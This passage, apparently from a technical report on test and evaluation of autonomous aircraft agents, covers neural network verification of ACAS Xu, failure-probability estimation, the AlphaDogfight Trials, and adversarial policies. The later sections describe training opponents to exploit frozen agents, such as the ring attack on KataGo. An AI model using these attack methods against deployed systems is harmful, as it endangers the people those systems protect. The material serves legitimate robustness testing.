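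No proof covered more than 0.05 percent of a network's inputs, and the attempt to prove the only claim about the whole input space ran out of time. A small region can still matter, and random tests would rarely land in it. But claim 3 shows that a proof can be correct and of little use. It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and the two aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. They will meet in less than a second, which is too soon for the strongest turn the network can advise, 3 degrees per second, to help much. A useful requirement would cover the same approach from much further out.

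Katz and colleagues also used the method to check whether small input changes could alter a network's advice. Testers would otherwise check this with clusters of closely spaced test points. At one point in one network, they proved that changing each input by up to 0.025 on the network's internal scale could not alter the advice. When they allowed changes of up to 0.05, they found one that did. The hardest of these proofs took four hours.

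### Faster proofs and their weak points

These networks are now a standard benchmark, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes them as the field's oldest. An annual competition includes 186 problems on them, each consisting of a network and a claim about it to check. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that tools had 116 seconds for each problem, although some of the original attempts took days or never finished.

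Times fell further the following year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists times of 1.1 to 2.8 seconds for a tool called PyRAT on each of 42 ACAS Xu problems. Reluplex had averaged between five minutes and 50 hours per network, depending on the claim. The best tools now calculate limits for all the units on a graphics processor and divide the region only where the limits are too loose, much as in the nine calculations above. A test team could repeat its proofs for a network of this size after every retraining.

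Eight of the 13 verification tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and gave one such answer, while NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94. Rounding is another weakness, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but the computer that runs the network rounds every number. Ladner and colleagues point out that a counterexample very close to the limit may appear or vanish depending on how the network is run. Katz and colleagues had already warned that Reluplex did not guarantee correct results with rounded arithmetic.

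One remedy is to have the tool write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes ways to shorten such proofs and tests them on six sets of problems, including ACAS Xu. They include every competition set on which the proof-writing version of the Marabou verifier runs reasonably well, so the extra assurance is still limited to fairly small problems.

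When a claim is false, testers also want to know how often the network violates it. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation for claim 2. One of the methods it was compared with timed out on every ACAS Xu problem, which suggests that measuring a failure region can be much harder than finding one point in it.

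### From the advice to the aircraft's path

Each of the ten claims is about a single piece of advice. A proof that the network always advises a turn does not show that the turn prevents a collision, because the proof would also have to include how the aircraft move.

The usual approach is reachability analysis. It starts with a set of positions and speeds, works out all the advice the network could give anywhere in that set, and then works out everywhere the aircraft could be one step later. It repeats this until the encounter ends. If none of the resulting sets includes a near mid-air collision, none can happen from those starting conditions. To keep the calculation manageable, each step slightly overestimates the set. These overestimates accumulate, and the set may eventually include collisions that could never occur, in which case the analysis can't establish whether a real collision is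 possible.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have completed such proofs for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. HCAS, the horizontal system, fixes both aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second. The paper also cites a comparison of methods for collision avoidance, which concluded that no existing tool can both settle every question and handle large problems. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) reports that benchmark problems of this kind use linear or fairly simple equations of motion, and that no tool had yet solved the spacecraft-docking problem. A proof about a whole dogfight seems a long way off, since the F-16 model in Search's Tunnel environment has 13 equations.

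Christensen and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty with a "safety net". They compare the network with the original table at every grid point and store the correct advice wherever the two differ. In flight, the system checks this short list first and uses the network only if the situation is not on it. Their networks matched at least 97 percent of the table, and the combined HCAS system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table. The system is guaranteed to match the table only at the grid points. The method also needs a table of correct answers, which an agent trained by trial and error does not have.

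### What a combat agent's testers can use

Proof can replace sampling for some of a combat agent's individual decisions. The agent on the X-62A received perhaps fewer than 100 numbers, which is many more than ACAS Xu's five inputs but not obviously too many for current tools. Suppose a team requires that the agent never command a steeper descent when it is below a certain height and already diving. Like the claims about ACAS Xu, this one concerns a region of inputs and one output. If the proof succeeds, the team needs no test points to check that decision and can use its flights to check whether the sensors and airframe behave as modelled. Requirements this simple are also the easiest for an in-flight monitor to enforce.

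Proof is harder if an agent carries information from one decision to the next, because the claim must then cover every memory the agent could hold. The alternative is to write out the whole sequence of decisions, with a copy of the network for each one. At ten decisions a second, a one-minute intercept requires 600 copies, or 180,000 units for a network as small as those for ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues had trouble with two copies and managed such proofs only on small networks. Tools have improved greatly since 2017, but the number of cases to check can still grow exponentially with the number of units.

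Tactical goals such as "complete the intercept" depend on hundreds of decisions and on what the target does, so no formula about one output can express them. Adaptive stress testing suits these goals better because it needs only a simulator and a way to recognise failure. However, it ranks failures by likelihood, which requires a model of how others behave. For ACAS Xa, that model came from radar records of pilots who were not trying to collide. An enemy will deliberately choose manoeuvres that the agent has rarely met, so a low probability in peacetime data is no reason to ignore a failure. A team could keep the likelihood term for wind, sensor noise and delays, but remove it for the opponent's manoeuvres and limit those only by what the enemy aircraft can physically do. It could also train an opponent to look for weaknesses.

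Testers cannot prove most of the claims they would want to about a network that takes camera images. A formula can limit the distance to an intruder, but nobody has a formula for all the images that contain one. Researchers instead prove that small changes to the pixels of a particular image do not alter the network's answer. Even on networks specially trained to be provably robust, a leading tool failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 such problems that Ladner and colleagues describe, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The pixel changes in these problems were at most 8/255 of full brightness. The successful proofs cover only images very close to the chosen ones, not a new runway, a different season or an aircraft seen against cloud.

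## A neural runway detector and the estimation of failure probability

Testers have no proof for a network that processes camera images, or for most of what a combat agent does, so they must estimate a probability of failure instead. Often their only evidence is a series of tests that all succeeded.

### What a run of successes is worth

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and the testers draw the conditions of each trial independently and at random from those expected in service. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 percent gives

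n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If n independent trials pass without a failure, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. An agent with failure rate p passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which this probability is 0.05, because an agent with a higher rate would pass them all less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so p is roughly 3/n.

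In the six-factor example, p is 1/729 and n is 2,183. Running 64 random trials would give only an 8.4 percent chance of finding the failure. In one 2026 campaign, the X-62A flew 27 intercepts in eight flights. At that pace, 2,183 intercepts would take about 647 flights, a third of the flights the 412th Test Wing makes in a year.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Flights at the X-62A's pace |
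|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 1% | 299 | 89 |
| 1 in 729 | 2,183 | 647 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8,876 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 888,000 |

The formula applies only to random trials, so the corner runs of a factorial design and the 12 tests of the covering array don't count towards n. The team can still use build-up if it draws all the points at random first and then flies every one in order of increasing hazard. If the team changes the agent after a failure, the count starts again.

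The test can also reject good agents. An agent that fails one-tenth as often as the 1-in-729 limit would have a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 2,183 trials. A plan that allows one failure needs about 3,460 trials to support the same claim.

### The limit on very low failure rates

The most commonly quoted requirement in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before failing. Even with ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

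*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that, for an observer with no prior opinion, software that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50 percent. The required failure rate of one in a billion hours is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

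Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing because the remaining faults rarely cause failures.

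One reply is that testers rarely start from ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini allow for this with a more general formula for the chance of surviving another t hours:

R(t) = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

The parameters a and b represent what the observer believed before the test. When a = 1, the prior is equivalent to b hours of earlier operation without failure. An observer who wants even odds of a million more failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test without failure must start with b = 999,000, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief. A developer's record is weak support for such a belief. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous products, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 86 percent after five products, and few developers have fielded that many combat agents.

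Testers can also make a weaker claim. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the advanced technology that adds risk also protects the crew from the enemy. A commander might accept an agent that misses one intercept in 100, which takes 299 trials without a miss to support. Nobody would accept collisions with friendly aircraft at that rate, so a plan needs a separate limit for each kind of failure. Ashmore, of the UK's defence science laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Testers will still be unable to support some claims. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes a model in which even rare failures of a self-driving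 car's decision-making noticeably raise the risk of an accident, and says that demonstrating a failure probability of one in a million "may be very challenging".

The third reply is to test in simulation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit and accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. At one second per run, 2,183 intercepts take 36 minutes, and three million take about 35 days on one processor. The doubt is then about the test equipment and the check that decides whether each run passed. If reviewers think there is a 5 percent chance that the simulator hides a real failure, no number of simulated runs can raise their confidence above 95 percent.

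### Testing more often where failures are likely

Random testing spends most of its runs on conditions that the agent handles well. Importance sampling takes more runs from conditions where failure seems likely, then corrects for having done so. Let s(x) be the probability of condition x in service and q(x) the probability that the testers choose it. Let f(x) be 1 if the agent fails there and 0 if it succeeds. Then

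failure probability ≈ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) · s(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose the testers in the six-factor example suspect trouble when closure speed, turn rate and sensor delay are all in their lowest thirds. They draw half their runs from those 27 cells and half from the whole envelope. Each run now has a 14 in 729 chance of landing in the failing cell, so 155 runs give a 95 percent chance of finding the failure, compared with 2,183 before. The testers count each failure as 1/14 of a failure, which keeps the average estimate of the failure probability at 1/729.

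A bad guess about where failures occur can be worse than no guess. If the testers put 99 percent of their runs in the wrong region and spread only 1 percent across the whole envelope, 2,183 runs have about a 3 percent chance of including the failing cell. The testers would nearly always report a failure rate of zero. If one run did land in that cell, its failure would count 100 times, and the estimate would be 33 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language models, describes this problem as under-coverage. The sampling can produce more failures and still give a useless estimate because it misses other failures that matter.

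Drawing half the runs from service conditions caps the weight of any failure at 2, and a wrong guess then at most doubles the number of runs needed. The cap also helps with error bounds that hold for a limited number of runs, because standard tools for deriving them, such as Hoeffding's inequality, need a known maximum for each result. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees of this kind.

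### 999 pictures of a runway

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) combined importance sampling with a surrogate model in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. They tested the method on a prototype network that finds the runway in pictures from a forward-facing camera, so that a civil aircraft can work out its position while landing itself. The test pictures came from the flight simulator X-Plane, and a failure was a picture in which the network missed the runway.

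The team varied two factors, the angle of the approach path (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). The team assumed that in service, angles cluster around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and that short distances matter most. With only two factors, the team does not have to describe every possible image, but the result does not cover weather, time of day or other airports unless they are added as factors.

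The surrogate is a Gaussian process adapted to pass-or-fail results, so its prediction f̂(x) is a probability of failure between 0 and 1, with an uncertainty σ(x). In each round t, the method refits the surrogate and chooses three new points:

1. To explore, it takes the point with the highest σ(x) · s(x)^(1/αt), where α is a constant. This favours uncertain conditions that are common in service.
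2. To refine the boundary, it takes the point with the highest [f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] · s(x)^(1/αt). The product f̂(1 − f̂) is largest where failure and success are equally likely.
3. To sample failures, it draws a random point from the region where f̂(x) + 0.1σ(x) is at least 0.5, favouring common conditions and the more certain failures.

As t grows, the exponent 1/αt shrinks towards zero, so s(x)^(1/αt) approaches 1 for every condition. The first two rules therefore favour common conditions at first and gradually come to weight rare ones equally.

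After the last round, the method lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two factors and calculates

failure probability ≈ Σ s(x)g(x) / Σ s(x)

where g(x) is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure and 0 if it doesn't. This is the importance-sampling formula with the same number of tests at every grid point. The surrogate fills in all 250,000 results, so this step needs no new pictures.

Moss and colleagues ran 333 rounds, totaling 999 pictures, and the network missed the runway in 571 of them. The estimated failure probability in service was 0.0058, or about one picture in 170. Random sampling from the assumed conditions would have produced about six misses in 999 pictures. The estimate settled after a little over 400 pictures.

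The 0.0058 has no error attached, because nobody knows the true value. The evidence for its accuracy comes from three artificial problems with known answers, also with two factors each. After 999 evaluations, the method's error was below 1 percent of the true value on all three. A Latin hypercube with the same surrogate was off by between 10 and 45 percent. A smaller trial, with 90 evaluations and two separate failure regions, compared the rules:

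| Rules used | Share of tests that failed | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 4% | 4% |
| Refine the boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Sample failures only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Exploration alone estimated the failure probability almost as well as the full method. The other two rules are useful because they produce many more failures for engineers to study. Boundary refinement without exploration can get stuck on one failure region and miss the other.

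These artificial problems have a few large failure regions, and the real detector may also have small ones that fall between the tested points. A direct check would need about 16,500 pictures drawn at random from the assumed conditions to measure a failure rate of 0.58 percent to within a fifth of its value. At one picture per second, this would take under five hours.

The figure is also a rate per picture, and a landing involves many pictures. Failures at neighbouring angles and distances tend to occur together, so an aircraft that enters a failure region may fail to detect the runway for several seconds. A few independent misses would hardly matter, because the next picture would correct them. A safety case needs the failure rate per landing, which requires simulating whole approaches.

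Adding factors makes the last step harder. A grid with 500 values for each of six factors would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ points. Moss and colleagues expect larger problems to need adaptive importance sampling, which improves q(x) as results arrive. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses this method, drawing each new test point from the surrogate's current estimate of where failures lie.

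### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

An agent under test may fail too rarely to train a surrogate, but earlier versions of it failed often. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used those early failures to train a second network, which predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training software had added to the agent's actions. Most of the examples came from the agent's own training, so they did not have to be generated separately.

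The team at DeepMind tried this on two simulated agents. One drove a racing car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other kept a humanoid body standing and failed if it fell. The testers drew 1,000 random starting conditions for the car or 10,000 for the humanoid, ran the agent only on the one the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table lists the median number of runs needed to find a failure, taken over five agents of each kind.

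| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The last two rows are for 95 percent reliability. By the zero-failure formula, random testing of the humanoid would need about 330,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the roughly 300,000 runs used to train it. A team that ran fewer tests could easily have concluded that the agent never fell.

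To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues drew starting conditions at random and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. They kept a start with a predicted risk of 81 percent nine times in ten, and one with a risk of 1 percent one time in ten. They then used importance-sampling weights to correct for this selection. The square root is the best choice when the predictions are correct and the same start can lead to either success or failure. Keeping starts in direct proportion to their risk would select too few low-risk starts, which together can account for many failures.

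The gain in estimating a failure rate was 14-fold for the car and 34-fold for the humanoid, much smaller than the gain in finding a single failure. Finding one failure requires only one good guess, but estimating the rate requires accounting for every kind of failure that matters.

The predictor also helped testers choose between versions. After 500,000 random runs spread over 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 versions had never failed, so the testers could not rank them. With the predictor, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have picked from random testing. Reliability went up and down during training, and the last version was not the safest, so a test team should not assume that the newest version of an agent is the safest.

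The method relies on the final agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures. In the six-factor example, an early version might fail in most cells where four or more of the six conditions hold. The predictor would then direct testers to the right part of the envelope. But if a fault in one cell appeared only late in training, perhaps as a side effect of a new manoeuvre, the early versions would have handled that cell well and the predictor would rate it as safe. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is often too low in such cases. It helps that a predictor trained on weak agents tends to overstate the risk, and the one for the humanoid gave higher risks to unfamiliar starting conditions. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running random tests alongside, so that the method never needs more than twice as many runs as random testing, but this limit helps little when random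 testing would need hundreds of thousands of runs.

They could confirm their estimates only because the simulation took little enough computing to measure the humanoid's true failure rate with 20 million random runs. A team that can run such a check hardly needs the predictor, so the teams that do need it have to take its coverage partly on trust. An outside test team also needs the developer's training records, as it does for set-difference coverage.

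### From starting conditions to sequences of events

The predictor considers only how a run begins. In an intercept, a failure may need both an unusual start and an unusual series of events after it, and the two probabilities multiply. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) works through this case. If one start in 100 is dangerous and one continuation in 100 from such a start ends in failure, random testing needs around 10,000 runs to find a failure, even with a perfect model of what follows each start. The paper proposes sampling starts and continuations together, favouring combinations that a learned score rates as close to failure. This works if the score rises near failures, so the method has the same weakness as boundary search when performance does not worsen as conditions approach failure.

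*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents a method that instead varies the sampling probabilities with the situation at each step of a run. A gust that is harmless at the start of an approach might then be sampled more often near the ground. On four simulated systems, the method's estimates were more accurate than those from random testing and other importance-sampling methods.

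Most of these results come from research models, but one trial used a commercial product. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two methods to an autonomous truck system. One was adaptive stress testing, the search that found near mid-air collisions in ACAS X, and the other was a newer method based on diffusion models. Both found failures where random testing had found none. This is good evidence that the search works on well-developed software, though finding failures is easier than estimating how often they occur.

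### Whose operating conditions?

Every failure probability here is an average over s(x), the assumed conditions of service, so a different assumption gives a different probability for the same agent. Suppose the six factors in the example vary independently and each lies in its failing third with the same probability.

| Chance that each factor is in its failing third | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 15,625 |
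| 33% | 1 in 729 |
| 50% | 1 in 64 |
| 80% | About 1 in 4 |

Moss and colleagues state that their estimate of the runway detector's failure probability depends largely on the assumed conditions. If the standard deviation of the approach angle were 1 degree instead of 0.5, the share of approaches outside the range of 2 to 4 degrees would rise from about 5 to about 30 percent. For a civil aircraft, engineers can determine the actual conditions from recorded flight data, because thousands of aircraft fly similar approaches every day and no one tries to hide the runway.

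No such record exists for air combat, because few air forces have fought recent air battles and those that have keep the details secret. In exercises, friendly pilots play the enemy according to what intelligence officers believe about enemy tactics. Even an accurate record would go out of date, because an enemy who learns that an agent handles slow, gently turning targets badly will fly that way on purpose. The operating conditions then depend on the agent's weaknesses, and data from before its first deployment cannot show that dependence.

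Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. But testers can bound the change. If no condition is more than k times as common in service as in the tests, the failure rate in service is at most k times the tested rate. Suppose an enemy controls altitude, closure speed and turn rate, and always chooses the third of each range in which the agent fails. Those conditions make up 1/27 of the tested envelope, so k is 27 and the failure rate rises from 1 in 729 to 1 in 27. A claim based on 2,183 failure-free trials would understate the failure rate by the same factor.

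One sensible response is to publish several estimates, each with its assumed conditions. With a surrogate model, each extra estimate requires only a new sum over the same predictions. Another is to average over weather, sensor delay and other conditions that nobody chooses, but take the worst case over whatever the enemy controls. In the example, the enemy can choose among 27 combinations of thirds. With 80 random trials in each, or 2,160 in total, the team could claim with 95 percent confidence for any one combination that the failure rate is below 1 in 27. This bound is much weaker than 1 in 729 for almost the same number of trials, but it does not depend on how often the enemy chooses each combination. The method still assumes that the enemy's choice is fixed before the intercept begins, whereas a real opponent watches the agent and responds.

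## The AlphaDogfight Trials and the problem of the opponent

The best-documented test of air-combat agents against opponents that fight back is a contest held in August 2020. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked eight teams to build agents that could fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, or close-range air combat. The teams had less than a year, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the tournament, and its agent then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger."

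### The rules and what they left out

The Lockheed Martin team, which came second, described the contest in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023). Each agent set its controls 50 times a second and received its opponent's position, speed, attitude and remaining health without sensor noise.

An aircraft lost health whenever it was inside a narrow cone, with an aperture of 2 degrees, ahead of its opponent's nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. With d as the distance in feet,

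damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

The rate was 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight still undecided after 300 seconds was a draw. Fortune (2020) described the weapon as essentially a laser beam, so neither side had to aim ahead of a moving target.

On the first day, the agents fought opponents built by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. On the second day, each pair of agents fought 20 times, from starting positions that ranged from offensive to defensive. The best four went on to a knockout round with neutral starts, followed by the fight against the pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset.

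DARPA's stated goal was to earn the respect of fighter pilots, and its programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, called the setting a "limited environment". In a later briefing, *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022), Javorsek credited the 5–0 result to better aiming and decision-making in "high aspect" fights, in which the aircraft meet roughly head-on. The contest was good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce such skills in a realistic flight model, but it could not show how an agent copes with false radar contacts, real bullets or a fight that begins before either side has seen the other.

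Five wins are also a small sample. An agent that wins 55 percent of its fights wins five in a row about 5 percent of the time, so the 5–0 result supports only a claim that the agent's win rate against this pilot is above 55 percent. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat the pilot 5–0, although it had clearly lost to Heron's in the tournament final, so the results against the pilot did not show the difference between the two agents.

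The scoring also rewarded tactics that a commander might refuse. In the final, Heron's agent usually won the first head-on exchange of fire with little health left. That counted as a full win, although with real aircraft, such an exchange would come close to destroying both.

### How Lockheed Martin chose its agent

Lockheed Martin's agent contained three networks for flying the aircraft and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. One of the three tried to get behind the opponent, one took aggressive shots and one took conservative shots. The team built 13 versions of the agent and ran each for 100 episodes against each of three opponents. The 100 episodes came from 50 starting positions, with the agent taking each side once per position. The table shows wins minus losses for 9b, the version the team entered, and 11b, its closest rival.

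| Opponent | Version 9b | Version 11b |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of the whole agent | 49 | 47 |
| The conservative shooter alone | 36 | 43 |
| The aggressive shooter alone | 49 | 36 |
| Total | 134 | 126 |

Without the aggressive shooter, 11b would have led by 90 to 85, so the choice of agent depended on the choice of opponents. It may also have depended on luck. If the 300 episodes were independent, each total would have a standard error of about 14, which is larger than the gap of 8. The highest of 13 noisy scores also tends to be too high. If all 13 versions had been equally good and their errors independent, the best total would have been about 23 too high on average. A second test of the chosen version, from new starting positions, would have removed this bias.

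The panel of opponents was also flawed, and more repetitions would not have fixed that. Pope and colleagues chose the three because they resembled earlier entries from competitors, but two were components of 9b and the third was its ancestor. The training pool also contained earlier versions and single networks, so 9b had probably trained against the opponents used to test it.

The final exposed a weakness in Lockheed Martin's agent. Inside 800 feet, it broke off to gain a better position, while Heron's agent kept coming and did more damage per shot. The Lockheed Martin team suspects that this weakness came from multiplying both aircraft's health by ten during training, which made the first exchange less decisive. Tests against this panel were unlikely to reveal the problem because both shooters had trained with the same extra health, and the early version contained one of them.

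The team also found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. At 50 decisions a second, these differences sometimes grew until a win became a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the later decimals of the inputs and outputs. A test plan should name the processor as well as the version of the agent, since results from one processor may not hold on another.

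### Why an opponent is not like altitude

Testers cannot order opponents the way they order altitudes. A result at 20,000 feet is some guide to 21,000, but testers cannot interpolate between results against Banger and Heron's agent, because nobody can say which opponent lies halfway between them. They also cannot split the range of opponents into thirds, and a covering array that treats "opponent" as a factor covers only the opponents on its list.

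An opponent also reacts and picks its moves to win, whereas adaptive stress testing, the search used on ACAS X, draws its disturbances from a model of normal behaviour. If the target in the six-factor example knows which altitude, closure speed and turn rate to choose, it can escape once in 27 intercepts instead of once in 729. A target that learns by trial and error would need 729 random attempts on average to escape for the first time, or about 12 minutes of simulation at one second per attempt. It could then repeat the choices that worked.

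Finally, wins need not be transitive. If agent A beats B and B beats C, C may still beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each row of the invented table below gives an agent's chance of beating the opponent named at the top of the column.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Equal mix of opponents | 90% B, 10% C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| B | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 55% |
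| C | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

Against an equal mix of opponents, the three agents look evenly matched, although every fight between two different agents has a certain winner. If testers expect the enemy to fly like B nine times in ten, they will choose A and report a 90 percent win rate. An enemy who learns this can fly like C every time, and A will never win. A force that picked A, B or C at random before each fight would win half its fights against any of the three. In this example, choosing at random among several agents protects a force better than always using the one with the best score.

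Exploitability measures this weakness as the gap between the result that perfect play guarantees and the agent's result against the opponent best able to beat it. Agent A's exploitability is 50 percentage points. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a complicated game, but any opponent that beats the agent gives a lower bound on it.

### Opponents trained to beat one agent

The direct way to look for such an opponent is to freeze the agent and train a second network to defeat it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues did this with simulated humanoid robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). In one game, a runner had to cross a line and a blocker had to stop it. The runner had trained for at least 680 million time steps. The new blocker trained for 20 million, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It learned to lie on the ground in a contorted position that made the runner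 fall over without being touched.

To check that the blocker won by confusing the runner, the team repeated the games with a runner that could not see where its opponent was.

| | Ordinary blocker wins | Trained adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner that sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Runner that cannot see the blocker | 78% | About 1% |

Which runner is better depends on the opponent, so this result is a measured example of the problem that the invented table illustrates. A blocker that moved at random won less than 1 percent of the time, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to win.

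These robots were not especially good at their games, and a stronger agent might have had fewer weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The team used less than 14 percent of KataGo's training compute to train an adversary that won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversary still won 72 percent when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo.

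### Attempts at defence

Training the agent against a known adversary works well against that adversary. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner, the blocker's win rate fell from 87 percent to about 10 percent. They then trained a new blocker against the improved runner. The new blocker won at least as often as the first had before the retraining, this time by tripping the runner.

The most thorough test of defences has been in Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked KataGo after its developer had added ring positions to its training. They also trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network.

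| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

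The defences made attacks harder, and the drop from 81 to 4 percent shows that searching further ahead can help a lot. But the separately trained adversary used less than 5 percent as much compute as the defended program, and nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the same ring.

Later work has done little to change this. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining two designs significantly lowered the original ring adversary's success rate from 70 percent, but defending against an existing adversary is easier than defending against a new one. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that a defence called PATROL works with one agent and one adversary if the defender already knows about the attacker. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attackers that faked sensor readings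 and defenders that filtered them took turns to improve. The defended robot reached its goal in 11 of 90 simulated missions with attacks that had succeeded against an undefended robot.

### From a Go board to a dogfight

None of these experiments attacked an air-combat agent. Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because the programs are far stronger than people, the adversary has few legal moves and the game is purely competitive. If defences fail in Go, they expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended settings. An agent like Lockheed Martin's raises a further concern because it acts directly on its networks' outputs, without the search that protected some Go programs. Against KataGo without search, the ring adversary won more than 99 percent of games.

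Other differences favour the aircraft. A Go adversary can make moves that any amateur would exploit, as long as KataGo doesn't. A pilot who wastes speed or altitude has less to use for the rest of the fight, whatever the agent does. The robot experiments suggest that such physical limits matter. In a sumo game where a robot lost as soon as it fell over, the trained adversary won 88 percent of games against one victim but only 62 and 45 percent against two others, which lost more often to ordinary opponents.

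The Go adversaries could also run their victim's network on any position they chose. To do the same, an enemy would need a copy of the agent, perhaps stolen or taken from a captured aircraft. Otherwise it would have to practise on an imitation. The original ring adversary won only 2.5 percent of games against the vision transformer, which it had never played before.

The Go results are therefore strong evidence that an agent can play excellently on average and still be beaten reliably with little effort, but they give no estimate of how likely this is for a dogfighting agent. A test team can find out for its own agent because it has access to the agent that an enemy lacks.

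### Choosing opponents for a test plan

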